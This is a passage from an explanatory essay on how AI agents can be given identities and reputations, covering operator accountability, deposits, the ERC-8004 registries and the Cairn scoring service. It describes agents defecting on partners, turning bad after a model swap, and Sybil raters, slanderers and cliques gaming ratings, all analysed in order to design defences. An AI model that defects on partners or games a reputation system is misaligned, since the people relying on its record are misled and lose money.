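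Suppose an operator runs 50 agents under one shared record, and each meets one partner per round. If one agent defects and all partners then stop cooperating with all 50, the operator gains 1 once and loses 50 in every later round. A continuation probability of 0.02 is enough to deter that. But the operator could have all 50 defect in the same round, before any partner learns of a defection. It would then gain 50, and the threshold would rise to one half, the same as with separate records. A shared record therefore gives an operator a strong reason to replace one misbehaving agent, but no additional reason to refrain from a coordinated fraud. Partners would also need a milder response than permanent refusal, because otherwise one agent's mistake would end cooperation with all 50.

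AI partners may not hold operators responsible by default, since Chen's agents blamed only the individual cheater. Blaming only the individual is reasonable when the members of a group act independently, but too lenient when one operator controls them all.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's services, where someone identifiable is in charge, but they expect it to fail in two stages. First, as agents delegate to other agents, the human at the top will take the blame for actions they hardly understand or control. Later, some agents will have no one behind them, for example because other agents created them or their owners abandoned them. The first problem is real, but an operator with little control can still withdraw the agent, and Chan and colleagues suggest that an insurer could take on some of the responsibility. Partners can deal with the second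 problem by refusing agents that have neither an answerable operator nor a deposit. A more ambitious answer, which Hu and colleagues take from Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, is a new type of company that AI systems run and people own, and that could hold property and be sued in its own name.

Courts and tribunals have already rejected the argument that a chatbot, rather than its operator, is responsible for what it says. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the airline made this argument unsuccessfully. The cheater may also be the operator rather than the agent, as in a later study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues.

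A deposit works even if nobody knows the operator, because whoever put up the money bears the loss. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make mass-produced identities unprofitable, but object that this is economic regulation, not reputation. The distinction hardly matters to a partner deciding whether to deal with an agent.

The third possible anchor is an exact version of the agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that treats the program as the identity. The prototype produces a cryptographic proof of who is operating the agent and which code ran, so partners can detect a substitution. But if the program sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, that company might update the model without changing the program, and a proof that covers only the program would not reveal the update. Hu and colleagues note that providers routinely update models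 without notice, so even the operator may not know that its agent has changed.

| Anchor | Who loses if the agent defects | What a model swap does |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone | Nobody, if a new name is free | The new model inherits a record it did not earn |
| Operator | The operator, through all its agents | The record still reflects how the operator chooses and supervises agents |
| Deposit | Whoever paid it | The money is still at risk, but there is no evidence about the new model |
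| Exact version | The operator, which has to build a new record | The record ends |

A record for each version gives the best prediction, but every update makes an honest agent a newcomer again. If newcomers are treated worse, operators will have a reason to delay updates, including ones that fix faults. Combining the anchors would reduce this problem, because partners could judge a new version by its operator's record until it had its own. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a similar combination, in which an agent's identity links its operator, service address, model or software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour.

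### Penalties that need no memory

*Deliberative Curation* notes that an agent penalised in one round may know nothing about it in the next. It therefore uses penalties to contain agents, limiting what they can do whether or not they have learned anything. An agent needs a certain reputation score to review other agents' contributions and a higher one to dispute a decision. Software enforces these restrictions, so the agent does not have to remember them. The paper also distinguishes agents that malfunction from agents that attack the system, because a faulty agent needs repair more than punishment.

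Containment may work better against an offender like Anchor, which penalties did not stop, but no direct evidence supports it yet, because the simulation in *Deliberative Curation* never triggered the graduated penalties. Containment limits a copyable agent only if the restriction also applies to the next copy, so it too must be tied to an operator or a deposit. An operator whose agent keeps losing access then has a reason to find out why.

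### What a verified identity proves

Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying AI agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127, a meeting in San Francisco of the engineers who write internet standards. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what this means for the people they act for. People may want to find out who must answer for an agent or to predict what it will do, and these two purposes are easy to confuse.

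Technical checks on an agent's identity show little about how it will behave. The Agent Name Service, a draft standard, gives an example in *Verifiable identity for AI agents* of a payment agent that passes three checks: its identity belongs to a particular internet domain, its registration is current, and it holds the right cryptographic key. An agent that passes all three can still defect in its next deal. The name in the example includes a version number, but none of the checks tests how that version behaves.

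Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that gives every agent a revocable link to at least one legal person.

Predicting behaviour requires other evidence, such as a track record or an inspection. Chan and colleagues suggest certificates that list an agent's tools, its abilities or how much it may do without human approval. A certificate's reliability depends on its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, probably because the seal was most useful to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways.

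### The ERC-8004 registries

The largest public attempt to give agents identities and reputations is ERC-8004. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025 for blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together. It has been in use on Ethereum since 29 January 2026 and has three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing its services. The owner can edit the file or transfer the token to someone else.
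- The Reputation Registry stores ratings, each consisting of a number and optional labels. Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can rate it. Raters may attach proof of payment but don't have to. They can revoke a rating but not delete it.
- The Validation Registry is meant to record independent checks, for example by validators that repeat the agent's work and lose money if they report falsely.

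The token proves who controls the registration. In the discussion thread for Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the language model is not part of the agent's signature, although it can significantly change the agent's behaviour. An operator could therefore swap the model and keep the agent's record, or even sell the token with its good record. A later draft of *ERC-8004* states that the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

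*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no Validation Registry in operation.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
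| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues looked for probable Sybils by tracing the wallet that first funded each rater and flagging raters with a common source. A common source does not prove common control, since one company may fund wallets for many independent customers. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than separate opinions.

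Even honest ratings are hard to interpret because the standard sets no common scale. Under the label "review", some raters used 0 to 5 and others apparently used 0 to 100, while ratings under other labels were revenue figures in dollars. The registry's summary is a plain average, which one extreme rating can distort. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to 0.

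Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but raters could still inflate an agent's average. Most agents have so few ratings that one extra rating of 100 typically lifts the average above 90. On Base, submitting that rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received 70 cents in payments. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, which an attacker can control only by supplying about half of all ratings. They also want raters to prove that a real payment or task took place, and to risk a deposit that grows with their influence.

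The standard's designers expected outside services to filter the ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found that services to judge the raters had yet to emerge. Filtering is also difficult because one person can register many agents. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that some people register dozens of agents from one wallet, while others use many wallets that register one agent each. Limiting the number of agents per wallet would stop only the first group.

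Registrations have grown far faster than signs of real use. At the start of December 2026, ASPERN, a site that tracks automated finance, counted about 2.36 million registrations across a wider range of blockchains. Ten addresses had written 34% of all ratings, and 92% of the rated agents had exactly one rater. An agent that looks up a stranger will usually find either no rating or feedback from a single rater.

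### How Cairn turns ratings into a score

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a rating service that does more to handle sparse and outdated evidence. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and submits a rating from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) afterwards.

Cairn uses a Beta model, which keeps two running totals for whatever it rates, α for good experience and β for bad, both starting at 1. A rating of 0.8 adds 0.8 to α and 0.2 to β, or half as much if the rater inspected a tool without using it. The estimated quality is α/(α + β). The part of each total above 1 halves every three days, so old ratings gradually lose influence.

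The estimate alone would treat one lucky result as strong evidence, so Cairn also calculates a confidence. If *n* is the evidence that remains, α + β − 2, then the confidence is *n*/(*n* + 3). The published score is

score = confidence × estimate + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

The score therefore stays near 0.5 when there is little evidence. The table applies this to an agent that gets six perfect ratings, then none for three days, then three ratings of 0 after its operator swaps the model.

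| | α | β | Estimate | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After six perfect ratings | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Three days later | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| After three ratings of 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Cairn never detects the swap, but forgetting limits the damage. Without forgetting, the agent's final score would be 0.60 instead of the same as a newcomer's. Only the confidence now distinguishes the agent from a newcomer, so a partner has to read both the score and the confidence. A single rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458, which protects honest newcomers from one malicious rater.

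Such quick forgetting holds down the scores of agents that work infrequently. An agent that does perfect work once every three days never gets above 0.60, because its record fades as fast as it grows. Bad records fade too. An agent with six ratings of 0 has a score of 0.25, which recovers to 0.47 if it does nothing for nine days. An offender can therefore recover without making amends. It also has less reason to whitewash, since waiting achieves almost the same result.

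Cairn has been used on a small scale, and at the time of the study it held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. Software can submit ratings automatically by having a small language model judge each interaction. Agents can also search Cairn by describing a task. The tool or source that the original rater had used appeared among the first five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time when most of its ratings were bad. An agent that searches this way could therefore miss warnings about badly rated tools and sources.

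Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate comments by 5,000 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.03) with the votes those agents had received. A second model largely agreed with the first, but the two could share a bias. The study did not test whether a good rating predicted how an agent behaved later.

### Liars, cliques and good behaviour used as cover

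Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in a simulation in which agents chose one another for tasks, received right or wrong answers and then submitted ratings. Some agents always answered wrongly. Cairn identified them almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random, with an F1 score of 1.00. The score was 0.94 when agents favoured partners with higher ratings-based scores. An F1 score of 1 means the system flagged all the agents that always answered wrongly and no others.

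It fell to 0.07 when agents refused any partner with a score below 0.5 or too little confidence, because nobody dealt with the suspects any more and no further evidence against them came in. That is partly a success, since an agent without customers can do little harm, but an agent with an undeserved bad score would have no chance to correct it. Strict exclusion made populations more resistant to free riders in Horibe and colleagues' experiments, but a system may also need to send suspects an occasional low-stakes task to keep its records accurate.

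Other agents behaved well at first and then began to give wrong answers, as in the model swap. Cairn caught 95% of them during the simulation and the rest when the simulation ran longer. A caught agent received little work while its bad record faded, then got new tasks and failed at least one before it was flagged again. The simulation counted every failure equally, so the result does not cover an agent that betrays a partner only once, on a very large deal.

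False ratings were the greater danger. Slanderers gave every other agent a 0, and colluders gave perfect ratings to members of their own clique and 0 to everyone else. Both did little damage while they were a minority. As the slanderers approached half of the population, the system began to flag nearly all honest agents. The system stopped detecting cliques once they were no longer a minority.

It is hard to ensure that most raters are honest when one party can run many of them. On Base, nine in ten ERC-8004 raters were probable Sybils, so an average of their ratings would mostly reflect what the attackers wanted, however carefully a formula weighted them. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each person or company instead of each address, which again requires knowing which raters belong to the same operator.
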